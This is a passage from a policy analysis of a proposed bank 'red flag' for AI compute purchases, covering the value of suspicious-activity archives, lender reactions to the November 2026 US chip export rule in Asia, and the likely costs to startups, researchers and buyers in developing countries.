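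Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, draws the opposite conclusion from the tax investigators' figures. He argues that if most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime, the government should get a warrant for the records instead of collecting them on everyone. Anthony works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to end the Bank Secrecy Act.

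He estimated the figure of 275 from the number of investigations the tax agency opened in earlier years. It seems to include only those that began with a SAR, and the same method gives about 308 for all filings. Either number is very small next to 28.7 million reports, but the tax agency is only one of hundreds of agencies that can search them.

Neither side can show how much the archive helps. There were reports on 88.6% of main subjects, but people under investigation for financial crimes often handle a lot of cash, and many would have a cash report on file anyway. A count of how many similar people who weren't under investigation also had one would help.

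FinCEN also searches the archive for patterns. Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026) describes how FinCEN analyzed 67,540 reports from three years and identified common signs, such as transfers along migration routes. Some of the travel agencies in those reports may have been lawful businesses that didn't know whom they were serving. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) covers a similar search of five years of filings. FinCEN described those filings as leads that can include lawful activity.

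In December 2025, FinCEN announced another search of the archive, in which it had analysed about 87,000 SARs and more than a million cash reports from near the Mexican border. Axios' *Treasury uses new tech targeting money lenders along Mexican border* (2025) reported that this had led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals to the tax agency and more than 50 compliance letters. These figures don't measure how accurate SARs are.

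When FinCEN drew six investigations from 87,000 SARs, it was examining whether just over 100 money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses had followed the anti-money-laundering rules themselves, not whether the customers named in the SARs were guilty. The six investigations are therefore better compared with the number of businesses than with the number of SARs. FinCEN investigated about 6% of the businesses and wrote to roughly half. The operation was unfinished, and Holland & Knight's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus On Escalating AML Enforcement* (2026) notes that fines and criminal referrals could follow.

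This use of the archive also encourages the over-reporting that Takáts describes. Holland & Knight expects FinCEN's new technology to increase financial institutions' risk of enforcement. If the government can search old reports for signs that a bank missed something, the bank has another reason to report everything now.

An archive of compute reports would be most useful when investigators had a tip from another source. If a whistleblower named a company that was secretly training a frontier model, investigators could search the archive for its name and perhaps find its owners, its other suppliers and a sister company that bought more servers. Five thousand reports on lawful buyers wouldn't hinder a search by name.

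However, timing matters more for covert developers than for smugglers. Prosecutors can still charge a smuggler two years after the sale, but by then a covert developer may have finished training the model. An archive also needs only a record of who bought what, so the bank doesn't have to label the buyer suspicious, a step that can lead it to close the buyer's account.

### Whether a rare true alarm is worth it

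A red flag can be worthwhile even if its precision is low. Most people want airport scanners even though they almost never find a bomb. In the covert-developer illustration, there are about 625 false alarms for each true one. If each false alarm costs banks, investigators and customers $10,000 in total, finding one covert developer costs about $6 million. For smugglers, there are about six false alarms for each true one, so finding a smuggler costs about $60,000.

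Finding a secret frontier AI project for $6 million would seem cheap to anyone who thinks the project could cause a catastrophe. Tired investigators might overlook three out of four real cases, which would raise the cost to about $25 million per project found, but that is still cheap for preventing a catastrophe.

The argument is weaker if there may be no covert developers, because the false alarms cost $50 million a year however many exist. If there is only a one in ten chance that even one exists, the expected cost of finding one is over $600 million. It would then make sense to first check whether chip sellers' records or satellite images of data centres could find the same project for less. If they would find it anyway, the bank's alarm adds very little.

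Supporters can also argue that FinCEN and BIS would be unlikely to have extended their Russian export-control alerts to the whole world if the first reports had been useless. That is a reasonable argument for flags aimed at chip smuggling, but a much weaker one for flags aimed at covert developers, who are probably far rarer and may not have to lie to anyone when they buy their servers.

The $10,000 cost of a false alarm is the least certain number in this calculation. If the bank asks one question and accepts the answer, a false alarm might cost $100, and finding a covert developer would cost about $60,000. If the bank closes the account and a small company can't pay for its servers, a false alarm could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

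## How lenders in Asia reacted to the US chip rule of November 2026

New US controls on advanced AI chips took effect on November 19, 2026, and within days banks had slowed or paused billions of dollars in loans to Asian data centres. This is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of how lenders behave when AI compute becomes a legal concern. But unlike a red flag, the controls can stop a borrower's chips from arriving, so lenders had reasons for caution that had little to do with compliance.

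### What the rule requires

BIS's rule has two parts that matter to lenders, one about where the chips are going and one about who will use them.

Under the country rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a risk of diversion there. Morrison Foerster describes an exemption for qualifying buyers that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The exporter has to report these sales to BIS. If a Malaysian company and an American one built identical data centres in Malaysia for the same non-Chinese customers, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for a licence.

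The customer rule applies worldwide, even when the buyer is American. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much computing a chip can do.

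BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one, so a company can't avoid the customer rule by spreading Chinese customers over several connected sites. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that if a foreign data centre won't or can't disclose who owns it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Refusing to disclose ownership used to be a red flag that might establish knowledge.

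Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule can therefore affect projects that banks have already paid for. It could still change, since BIS is taking public comments until January 19.

### How many chips reach the threshold

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is then 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 chips. (Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the work. BIS doesn't count that.)

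| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

An AI server usually holds eight of these chips, so 42 servers with B200s would be enough. If each chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server, the 42 servers would cost about $17 million. The hypothetical twelve-person company that spends $3 million on servers would get about 60 chips and could rent all of them to Chinese customers without a licence under the customer rule. In Singapore, it would still need a licence under the country rule, which doesn't use this threshold.

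BIS counts only the computing power that a data centre's Chinese customers get, so a huge data centre with a few small Chinese users could stay well below the threshold. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. That is roughly right for a data centre that rents most of its chips to Chinese companies.

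### The four delayed loans

On November 25, Bloomberg reported that four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Faisal, who summarises the report, names three of the borrowers (Bridge Data Centres, Aolani and Digital Halo) and adds that nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

The fourth company is probably GMI Cloud, an American firm that wanted $300 million to buy chips for the Chinese company Tencent to use at a site in Thailand (The Business Times' *Nvidia partner GMI Cloud seeks US$300 million loan to buy chips* (2026)). Its loan and the other three total $7.75 billion. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), a Spanish version of Bloomberg's story, also lists GMI Cloud among its subjects.

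| Borrower | Site | Known Chinese customer | Loan | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | Malaysia | ByteDance | $6.6 billion | Some held off to do more checks |
| Aolani Cloud, based in Singapore | Malaysia | ByteDance | $480 million | Bankers froze work on the loan |
| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | Malaysia | Alibaba | $372 million | One bank decided not to take part |
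| GMI Cloud (probably) | Thailand | Tencent | $300 million | A private credit fund pulled out |

A fund pulled out of a $300 million loan for a Thai data centre, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The report doesn't name the borrower.

The $7.8 billion total overstates the size of the pause. Bridge was asking banks to more than double an existing loan to about $6.6 billion, according to *贝恩资本旗下Bridge Data Centres据悉拟将贷款规模扩大至66亿美元*, a brief from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Up to $3.3 billion of the total may therefore be money Bridge had already arranged to borrow, which would leave about $4.5 billion of new lending across the four loans.

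Aolani's loan is the clearest case of lenders worrying about the law. Aolani had just begun inviting banks to join when the US government announced the rule on November 16. Within two days, bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or not joining because they feared violating the restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to complete the project in full compliance with the rule.

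To protect themselves without giving up Bridge as a customer, the American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan added a loan clause that makes Bridge responsible for following US export controls and could let the banks declare a default if Bridge breaks them. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, relays Bloomberg's report that the clause is more specific than the usual sanctions terms and that the banks' head offices in New York made the decision.

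The rule may not be the only reason for the clause, since a careful bank might have wanted stricter terms for Bridge anyway. Bridge used to sell computing power to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under US investigation over alleged chip smuggling, and replaced it with another cloud provider earlier in 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### Questions for borrowers outside the four loans

In September, Zankore, a small Indonesian cloud provider that the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion. Its lenders include Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank. They are now asking whether Zankore can legally receive the chips and use them in Indonesia, and what happens if the United States delays, denies or withdraws a licence, as Reuters reports in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).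 Efforts to bring in more lenders have stalled, and Zankore hasn't drawn any of the money.

The Reuters story doesn't mention any Chinese customers or owners of Zankore. Lenders have reason to worry simply because its chips are going to Indonesia, and they have questioned it even though Nvidia is a partner.

PaleBlueDot, a Californian company, wants about $600 million for a site in South Korea. South Korea isn't one of the five countries, but the site is meant to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, so lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot needs a licence. It probably does if most of the chips are for Xiaohongshu. Even a tenth of the money would buy 1,200 B200s at $50,000 each, several times the number needed to pass the threshold.

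The US-headquarters exemption seems to have helped few of the borrowers in the news. GMI Cloud and PaleBlueDot are American companies and Bridge has an American owner, but all three have Chinese customers or plan to have them, so the customer rule can still apply to them.

Lenders may not require proof of a licence before borrowers draw funds as often as The News International suggests. Reuters attributes the claim to Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, who said only that lenders "may" require it. Purush also expects data centres to ask customers who will use the computing power, and to make them report changes in ownership or use. Two other people told Reuters that lenders might cancel a signed but undrawn loan if the borrower couldn't get a licence.

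Faisal reports that Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks began reviewing their data centre clients, and that loan bankers in Singapore warned that lending for AI chips in the region could slow for six to twelve months. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had been arranging for investors to take on the risk of about $1 billion of loans, but 中财网 says that this slowed.

Bankers and analysts told Reuters that data centre loans can still be lucrative with the right borrowers, and these reactions do not amount to a general retreat. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised a record $36.9 billion for data centres in 2026 up to December 2, which was 45% more than in 2025. But nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total is very weak evidence of how lenders responded.

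### How much of the business is tied to China

A pause in lending would mostly affect the projects that worried the US government if almost all data centres in the region served Chinese companies, and mostly other borrowers if few did. Estimates of the share serving Chinese companies vary greatly.

Natixis, a French bank, counted $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) to Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. It put loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants at $3.6 billion, or 7.5% of the total. By contrast, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of the region's data centre capacity at roughly 32% to 63%. Garcia Herrero, Natixis's chief economist for Asia-Pacific, writes that Chinese firms "dominate" the market for renting computing power there.

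These figures measure different things, and a Chinese company could rent a large share of the region's capacity from data centres it doesn't own. Bridge has an American owner and serves ByteDance, so it might not count as a project with Chinese owners and tenants. Its existing loan could be as large as $3.3 billion, and if Natixis had included a loan that large in the 7.5%, almost nothing would be left for all other China-linked borrowers. So the 7.5% figure probably leaves out many data centres with Chinese customers but not Chinese owners.

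The capacity estimate is better for judging who uses the chips, but its range is wide. It implies that between 37% and 68% of capacity has no Chinese link, compared with 92.5% of lending in the Natixis figure. Not all borrowers without a Chinese link need a licence, because some are American and others may have all the chips they need. Still, even the lowest figure suggests that the country rule covers many companies with no known connection to China.

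Even the totals are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg counts about $49 billion of loans to data centre companies across Asia-Pacific since 2023 (The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026)), almost the same as Natixis's figure for Southeast Asia alone. Dealogic's figure for 2026 is $36.9 billion, up 45%, which implies about $25 billion in 2025. Those two years together exceed Bloomberg's total for four. The three sources must be counting different kinds of loans, so dividing one source's number by another's would be a mistake.

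### Whether the lenders overcomplied

Even a bank that didn't fear penalties could have paused these loans. Suppose it plans to lend $100 million and would earn $8 million over the life of the loan. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the borrower doesn't get its licence, in which case the bank loses half the money because the borrower has already spent it on deposits and construction. The expected loss is $10 million and the expected gain is $6.4 million, so the bank should wait.

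This is credit risk, the danger that a borrower won't repay. The keep-or-drop formula for bank accounts leaves it out because a bank doesn't lose money on an ordinary deposit account when the customer's servers fail to arrive. Credit risk matters a great deal for a loan to be repaid by renting out chips. Purush pointed out that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest.

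Supply was also uncertain. Nvidia restricted deliveries to Southeast Asia, according to a headline that appears beside the article *Инвестиции в дата-центры оказались заморожены из-за проблем с производством чипов* on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. The source is weak, but if the headline is right, even a lender unconcerned with export law had good reason to wait.

Asking for a licence before releasing the money deals with much of this risk, since the bank keeps its money until the chips can legally ship. It is also a sensible way to comply with the law, because BIS bars banks from financing goods when they know that a violation is about to happen. A bank that paid for Aolani's chips without a licence, knowing that ByteDance would use them, could be in serious trouble. So the request could come from a bank that was worried about repayment, simply following the rule, or overcomplying.

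Overcompliance would be easier to recognise if lenders refused a borrower who already had a licence or clearly didn't need one. None of the six named borrowers fits that description. Five serve Chinese customers or planned to, and the sixth, Zankore, is in Indonesia. But journalists are more likely to hear about a $480 million loan for ByteDance's chips than about a small Malaysian company whose bank stops responding, so the lack of news reports about such refusals is only weak evidence that there are none.

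There are some signs that fear of the law mattered, including the discussions about Aolani's loan. Also, about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms hadn't changed their loan terms, and that American banks faced the greater risk if something went wrong. All of Bridge's lenders face much the same risk of default, so a difference between American banks and the rest probably has more to do with legal exposure. But the bankers said this by November 18, a day before the rule took effect, and some of their firms may have changed their terms since.

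A recent sell-off in AI shares had already made some lenders nervous about lending more to the sector, The Business Times reported. Some of the fall in lending may also come from companies putting off loans. *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing* (Tan, 2026) cites a Jefferies analyst who said data centre operators would reassess their expansion plans while they sought clarity on licences.

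Waiting to lend also costs the banks little, because data centres make up about 3% to 5% of loans at Singapore's three largest banks and only 0.6% at Maybank in Malaysia. But the Singapore banks had been counting on data centres for growth, so they have a reason to learn the rules and start lending again.

The episode shows that banks respond very quickly to a legal change involving AI compute, but it is weak evidence of whether they overcomply. A red flag would probably cause a milder reaction because it wouldn't stop any chips from shipping, so most of the credit risk would disappear. The extra loan terms and the questions about end users could well remain.

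A red flag could be worse in one respect. If Zankore gets a licence, it can show it to its lenders, and that would answer most of their questions. A customer who matches a red flag has no official document that settles the matter, so each new bank can ask the same questions again.

Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote on November 24 that operators and lenders would probably stay careful about new projects even if the United States reversed the rule at once. Charities similarly found that some caution remained after FATF softened its warning about them.

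### Data that could separate credit risk from overcompliance

The rule is only a few weeks old, and most borrowers don't yet know whether they will get a licence. Several comparisons should become possible during 2027:

- **Borrowers with licences.** If lending to them returns to normal, lenders were mostly waiting for the chips or for legal certainty. If banks keep refusing them at any interest rate, overcompliance is more likely. Garcia Herrero told Tan that future lending would favour "clear non-China end users", so licensed data centres with Chinese customers are the ones to watch.
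- **Borrowers that don't need a licence.** An American company with a data centre in Malaysia and no Chinese customers is exempt, although the exporter has to report the sale. If it gets worse terms than a similar company in Japan, its lenders are probably reacting to the location and not to the rule.
- **Loans with a guarantee.** Nvidia has offered to guarantee some customers' financing. A guarantee protects the lender if the borrower can't pay, but it doesn't make an illegal shipment legal. If guaranteed loans go ahead while similar unguaranteed ones don't, credit risk was the main obstacle.
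- **Loans for chips that have already arrived.** These carry no delivery risk. If the data centre has no customers covered by the rule, a bank that still tries to get out of the loan is harder to defend.
- **American and foreign banks in the same deal.** They share the borrower's credit risk but not the same fear of US regulators. If American banks leave and the others stay on the same terms, the law is the likelier reason.

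GMI Cloud was offering lenders yields in the low teens before the rule, so lenders already considered its loan risky. A lender worried about repayment can often ask for a higher rate or more security, whereas one afraid of breaking the law may refuse at any interest rate. Total lending could fall by the same amount in both cases, so researchers would also need to know the interest rates and the reason for each refusal.

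## What startups, researchers and buyers in developing countries would lose

How much a compute red flag could hurt someone depends mainly on how they get compute, because that determines what their bank sees. A doctoral student who rents a few chips from Amazon with a credit card would probably never notice the red flag. If a young cloud company in Africa bought $20 million of servers, both its own bank and a correspondent bank could hold the payment, and the company's customers would have to wait too.

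The table lists buyers roughly from least to most exposed. The last column is a judgement, since FinCEN hasn't issued such a red flag.

| How the buyer gets compute | What a bank sees | What the red flag could do |
|---|---|---|
| Free cloud credits or a shared national machine | Nothing | Nothing |
| A large cloud company, paid by card | A cloud bill | Almost nothing |
| A small local cloud provider, paid monthly | A modest domestic payment | Nothing directly, but the provider may run short of chips |
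| A server that a university buys | A long-standing customer paying a hardware seller | A question to the purchasing office |
| A year's rental from a small cloud provider, paid in advance | One large wire to an unfamiliar company | A held payment and a request for the contract |
| Servers that a startup buys | A large wire from a new company to a hardware seller | A held payment, extra documents, perhaps a closed account |
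| Servers that a small cloud provider buys abroad with a loan | A loan file and a large wire through a correspondent bank | Any of these, or a refused loan |

### Startups

Most companies that build AI products use models that run on someone else's chips. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 305 executives, according to SaaStr (2026), a site for software founders. Of the executives' companies, 80% paid for access to another company's model, 40% used open models and 37% used models they had built themselves. Some of these companies earn more than $500 million a year, so the survey isn't only about startups.

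AI startups spend a lot on compute. At companies whose AI products are already growing, running the models accounts for 23% of the products' costs, and infrastructure and cloud services for another 17%, according to a second SaaStr article on ICONIQ's data. But a bank sees this spending as ordinary software and cloud bills, which it has little reason to question. Young startups may not have a bill at all, because cloud companies give them free credits. Thunder Compute, a smaller competitor, lists credits of up to $200,000 from Amazon and Google and $150,000 from Microsoft.

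A startup is more exposed if it trains its own models. According to Epoch AI, a research group, compute in 2025 made up about 70% of expenses at Anthropic, 62% at Z.ai and 57% at MiniMax. Banks would work hard to keep customers of that size. A new company with the same needs would have more trouble, because it often has to pay in a way that looks odd.

Nishball, Cheang and Fong write in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (2026) that few small cloud providers still rent out chips for as little as a year, and that some of those want up to 100% of the money in advance. They put the price of one of Nvidia's newer chips, the GB300, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract. Prepaying for 64 of them would cost a startup 64 × 8,760 hours × $6.75, or about $3.8 million. Its bank would see a company a few months old send much of its investors' money to a business it had never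 paid before.

If the bank held that wire for three weeks, the provider could easily rent the chips to somebody else. If the bank later closed the account, the startup would still owe whatever it had agreed to pay, and the closure would also interrupt salary payments, which are unrelated to the chips. A co-founder of the cloud company Nebius recalled at a panel hosted by The Information that, during an earlier chip shortage, some startups signed three- or four-year contracts without knowing whether they would survive that long.

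More startups may become exposed. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that used to lease capacity from cloud firms and resell it. They are finding it harder to lease enough, so some have begun to buy chips, which moves them towards the bottom of the table.

### Researchers

University researchers mostly use chips that others bought. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

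Published papers give a similar picture. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 conference papers about large general-purpose models and found a median of four GPUs per paper. Only about one paper in six gave a number. The true median is probably a little higher, because where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than they had reported.

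Many universities run their own clusters. Australian institutions averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). A bank sees such a cluster only when the university pays for it. At $50,000 a chip, an eight-chip server would cost about $400,000. That payment is large enough to notice, but the bank knows the university and can ask its purchasing office for a copy of the order. There will often be a grant agreement too, since about 85% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' data that identified a type of funder had government funding.

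American researchers can also apply for free computing time on shared machines. Allen and Taufer report that the main national programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions, and that a newer pilot for AI research supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Researchers don't pay for this time, so banks have no purchase to flag. But the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of these national machines from 2014 to 2023 and roughly three-quarters of the computing time, so researchers at other institutions are less likely to have this alternative. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and if free computing time becomes scarcer, more researchers will have to rent chips.

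Renting a few chips from a large cloud company still wouldn't expose researchers much, since four chips at $6.75 an hour each cost only about $4,500 for a week. Researchers at small non-profits or new private labs who buy their own servers have the most to lose. Authors surveyed by Hao and colleagues reported a median project length of 123 days, so a three-week delay would take up about a sixth of a typical project.

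Less compute may not make research much worse. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2025. A small group of papers used a large share of the GPU power, but GPU power explained little of the variation in citations. This is only modestly reassuring, because researchers who couldn't get any chips wouldn't have published a paper to count.

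### Buyers in developing countries

Compute is far scarcer in Africa than in the United States. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) puts the continent's supply at roughly 15,000 GPUs, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that companies and researchers there have historically had to rent compute from data centres in Europe or the United States.

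Buyers who rent compute abroad usually have to pay in dollars. An industry figure interviewed by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard said that finding foreign currency for these bills is often difficult and expensive. Rest of World's *Nigerians Are Building Affordable Alternatives to AWS and Google Cloud* (2025) reports that the naira also lost around 70% of its value against the dollar between 2020 and 2024. So a Nigerian startup may already struggle to pay a cloud bill that an American startup would put on a card. A bank's questions would add to the difficulty, although a payment to Amazon is still one of the easiest to explain.

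Some customers avoid the foreign payment by using a local provider. In South Africa, Stratos Lab now rents out a cluster of more than 400 Nvidia B300 chips to businesses, developers and research teams. Goldstuck notes in *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud* (2026) that paying locally removes some of the complications of buying cloud capacity offshore.

But a provider still has to import the chips. Buying 400 at $50,000 each would cost $20 million, and paying in dollars would normally require a correspondent bank. The customers' small local payments would look ordinary, but the provider's wire could match several red flags. If the provider rented out the chips at $4 an hour, roughly the rate Nishball and colleagues give for six-year GB300 contracts, a three-week delay would hold up about $800,000 of revenue. The provider could earn some of that later, but rental prices tend to fall as chips age.

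One or two purchases can matter a great deal in a market this small. Cassava Technologies, an African data centre company, plans to install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in five countries for $720 million, according to the headline of *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). Those GPUs would equal about 80% of the continent's estimated current supply. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, adds that Cassava's Cape Town site is already full and that the company is seeking investors in the United States and the Middle East. Cassava is well known and works with Nvidia, so it could answer a bank's questions much more easily than a new competitor.

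Large cloud companies are easier to reach in Asia. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as operating data centres in Singapore and India and having opened or announced them in Indonesia. A startup in Jakarta or Mumbai can therefore rent from a company that every bank recognises. The local firms that build data centres are more exposed, as the loan delays of November 2026 showed. *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026) reports that about 40% of Southeast Asia's planned capacity is in Malaysia, so if banks grew wary of Malaysia alone, it would affect much of the region.

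The evidence from Latin America covers what countries could build, not how buyers pay. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) concludes that Brazil and Mexico could train useful models, though not the most advanced ones, without immediate access to the newest chips, by running older chips for longer. A project planned to run for months can absorb a three-week delay fairly well. But a project using older chips needs more of them to do the same work in a given time, and they often come from resellers, whom banks may find harder to check than Nvidia's main partners.

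Nobody appears to have measured how often compute buyers in these regions have payments held or accounts closed. The charity survey shows that such problems can be common for one type of customer, but there seems to be no equivalent survey of AI companies.

### Putting a number on the harm

A simple formula for the yearly cost to lawful buyers is:

cost = flagged lawful buyers × (chance of delay × cost of delay + chance of exit × cost of exit)

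Here "delay" means the buyer gets the compute late or after extra paperwork. "Exit" means the buyer gives up the purchase or loses its loan or account.

Suppose that the red flag matches 5,000 lawful buyers, as in the earlier illustration, that 20% of them suffer a delay costing $20,000 on average, and that 1% exit at a cost of $500,000 each. The average cost per flagged buyer is then 0.2 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $9,000, and the total is $45 million a year.

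Those numbers are guesses. The assumed average cost of a delay is far below the $800,000 in the South African example because most flagged buyers would be much smaller and many could wait without losing anything. The next table changes one guess at a time, holding the others fixed, to show which matters most.

| Assumption | Low value | Total cost | High value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
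| Flagged lawful buyers | 2,500 | $22.5 million | 10,000 | $90 million |
| Chance of delay | 5% | $30 million | 50% | $75 million |
| Cost of delay | $5,000 | $30 million | $100,000 | $125 million |
| Chance of exit | 0.1% | $22.5 million | 10% | $270 million |
| Cost of exit | $100,000 | $25 million | $2 million | $120 million |

The chance of exit matters most, mainly because it is so uncertain. A 10% chance would be extreme but possible, since Finnish banks reject about 10% of organisations' applications for all reasons combined. If banks almost never closed an account or refused a loan over a compute red flag, most of the remaining cost would come from paperwork and waiting. If the government exempted small orders, the number of flagged buyers could also change by much more than the table allows.

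Even with the original assumptions, 50 buyers would bear $25 million of the $45 million cost. Almost no buyer would lose an amount close to the $9,000 average. Most flagged buyers would lose nothing, 1,000 would be annoyed, and a few dozen might lose their business.

The formula leaves out two groups. The first is customers of small cloud providers, who don't match the flag but lose service if their provider exits. If each exit cost 20 customers $10,000 apiece, that would add $200,000 to the cost of an exit and $10 million to the total. The second is companies that never try to buy servers because they expect trouble from their bank.

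On the other hand, the $500,000 that an exiting company loses overstates the loss to society as a whole. When a small provider loses a sale, another provider often gets it, so part of the company's loss becomes a competitor's gain.

### Whether business would move to the largest cloud companies

That competitor would often be Amazon, Microsoft or Google. *LLM Harms* (2025) repeats an estimate that the largest American cloud companies control 60% of high-end AI computing capacity. These companies can answer a bank's questions cheaply, and their customers rarely face such questions.

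Lenders already prefer large companies, even when no red flag is involved. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues wrote that lenders wouldn't finance a small cloud provider's chips unless a large, creditworthy cloud company had agreed to rent them or guarantee the deal. They wrote that most banks still understood little about the business and relied on the large company's credit rating instead. A red flag for compute purchases would give those banks another reason to rely on that rating.

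In their model, raising a provider's borrowing cost from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%, or roughly two points of margin for each point of interest. If a bank charged one point more to cover the extra compliance work, it would therefore hurt a small provider without ruining it, but refusing to lend would do much more damage.

If banking trouble holds up a small provider for a year, customers who switch to a large company may never come back. Tech Safari, a newsletter about African technology, points out that by the time African startups have used up Google's free credits, they have built so much on its systems that they are unlikely to leave.

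In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed forecast of who would gain from tighter rules. The US government had just announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips fairly freely, and countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries were in the second tier, which capped the number of chips each could receive. Companies could get around the cap by winning approval as trusted buyers, for which they had to meet 19 requirements and satisfy four government departments.

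Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) predicted in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that Microsoft, Google and Amazon would benefit at the expense of foreign providers and small cloud companies in the second tier. They called this regulatory capture, meaning that the rules served the companies they were supposed to control.

Patel and colleagues didn't expect every large company to gain or every smaller one to lose. They thought Oracle had the most to lose, because trusted American buyers could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one second-tier country, and Oracle's plans went far over the limits. They expected the largest specialist AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to be mostly unaffected. They also thought the total number of chips shipped might hardly change, because buyers would move their projects to other countries or other owners.

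The government dropped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply, so nobody could test the forecast. The forecast is also only a loose guide to the effects of a red flag, which wouldn't cap anyone's purchases. A red flag would still add paperwork, which weighs more heavily on small companies.

Buyers would probably adapt, as they did in Nigeria. After the naira fell sharply in 2023, demand for Nigerian cloud providers surged because they charged in naira, and business moved away from the largest cloud companies. TechCabal's *Nigerian cloud providers undeterred by AWS naira payments move as competition intensifies* reports that Amazon later began to accept naira too, although it still based its prices on the dollar, and that one local provider claimed to be 30–35% cheaper. A compute red flag would help local providers less, because they would need to make the large foreign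 payments that banks questioned.

Nvidia also has a strong interest in keeping small providers in business, because it doesn't want to depend on a few giant customers. It has begun to promise some small providers a minimum income from their chips, which persuades lenders to finance them. In one of Nishball and colleagues' examples, Nvidia takes about 18% of the provider's rental income over six years in return. That is expensive, but the provider couldn't have built its cluster without the promise. The arrangement helps only the providers that Nvidia chooses.

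Some shift towards the largest companies seems likely, but a red flag alone would probably cause only a small one. No study has measured it. Researchers could compare small providers' prices, loan terms and customer numbers before and after FinCEN published the red flag, but they would have to start collecting the data beforehand.

### Sellers and payment channels outside US reach

Some buyers might instead look for chips or payment services that the United States can't easily monitor. Nigel Green, who heads a financial advisory firm, told Gibson that each time the US has tightened access to chips, "companies have found another way in", but he was talking about Chinese companies that the rules were meant to stop. A lawful buyer has much less reason to go to such trouble, unless its bank has already turned it away.

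Some companies are willing to pay each other partly outside the usual correspondent banks. *Nala secures $50 million credit line to expand stablecoin payment network* (Abuya, 2026) describes rising demand for faster business payments through a network that uses stablecoins, digital tokens that follow the value of a currency such as the dollar. This isn't evidence that anyone buys AI servers this way. The seller would have to accept the payment, and US export controls would still apply to the chips.

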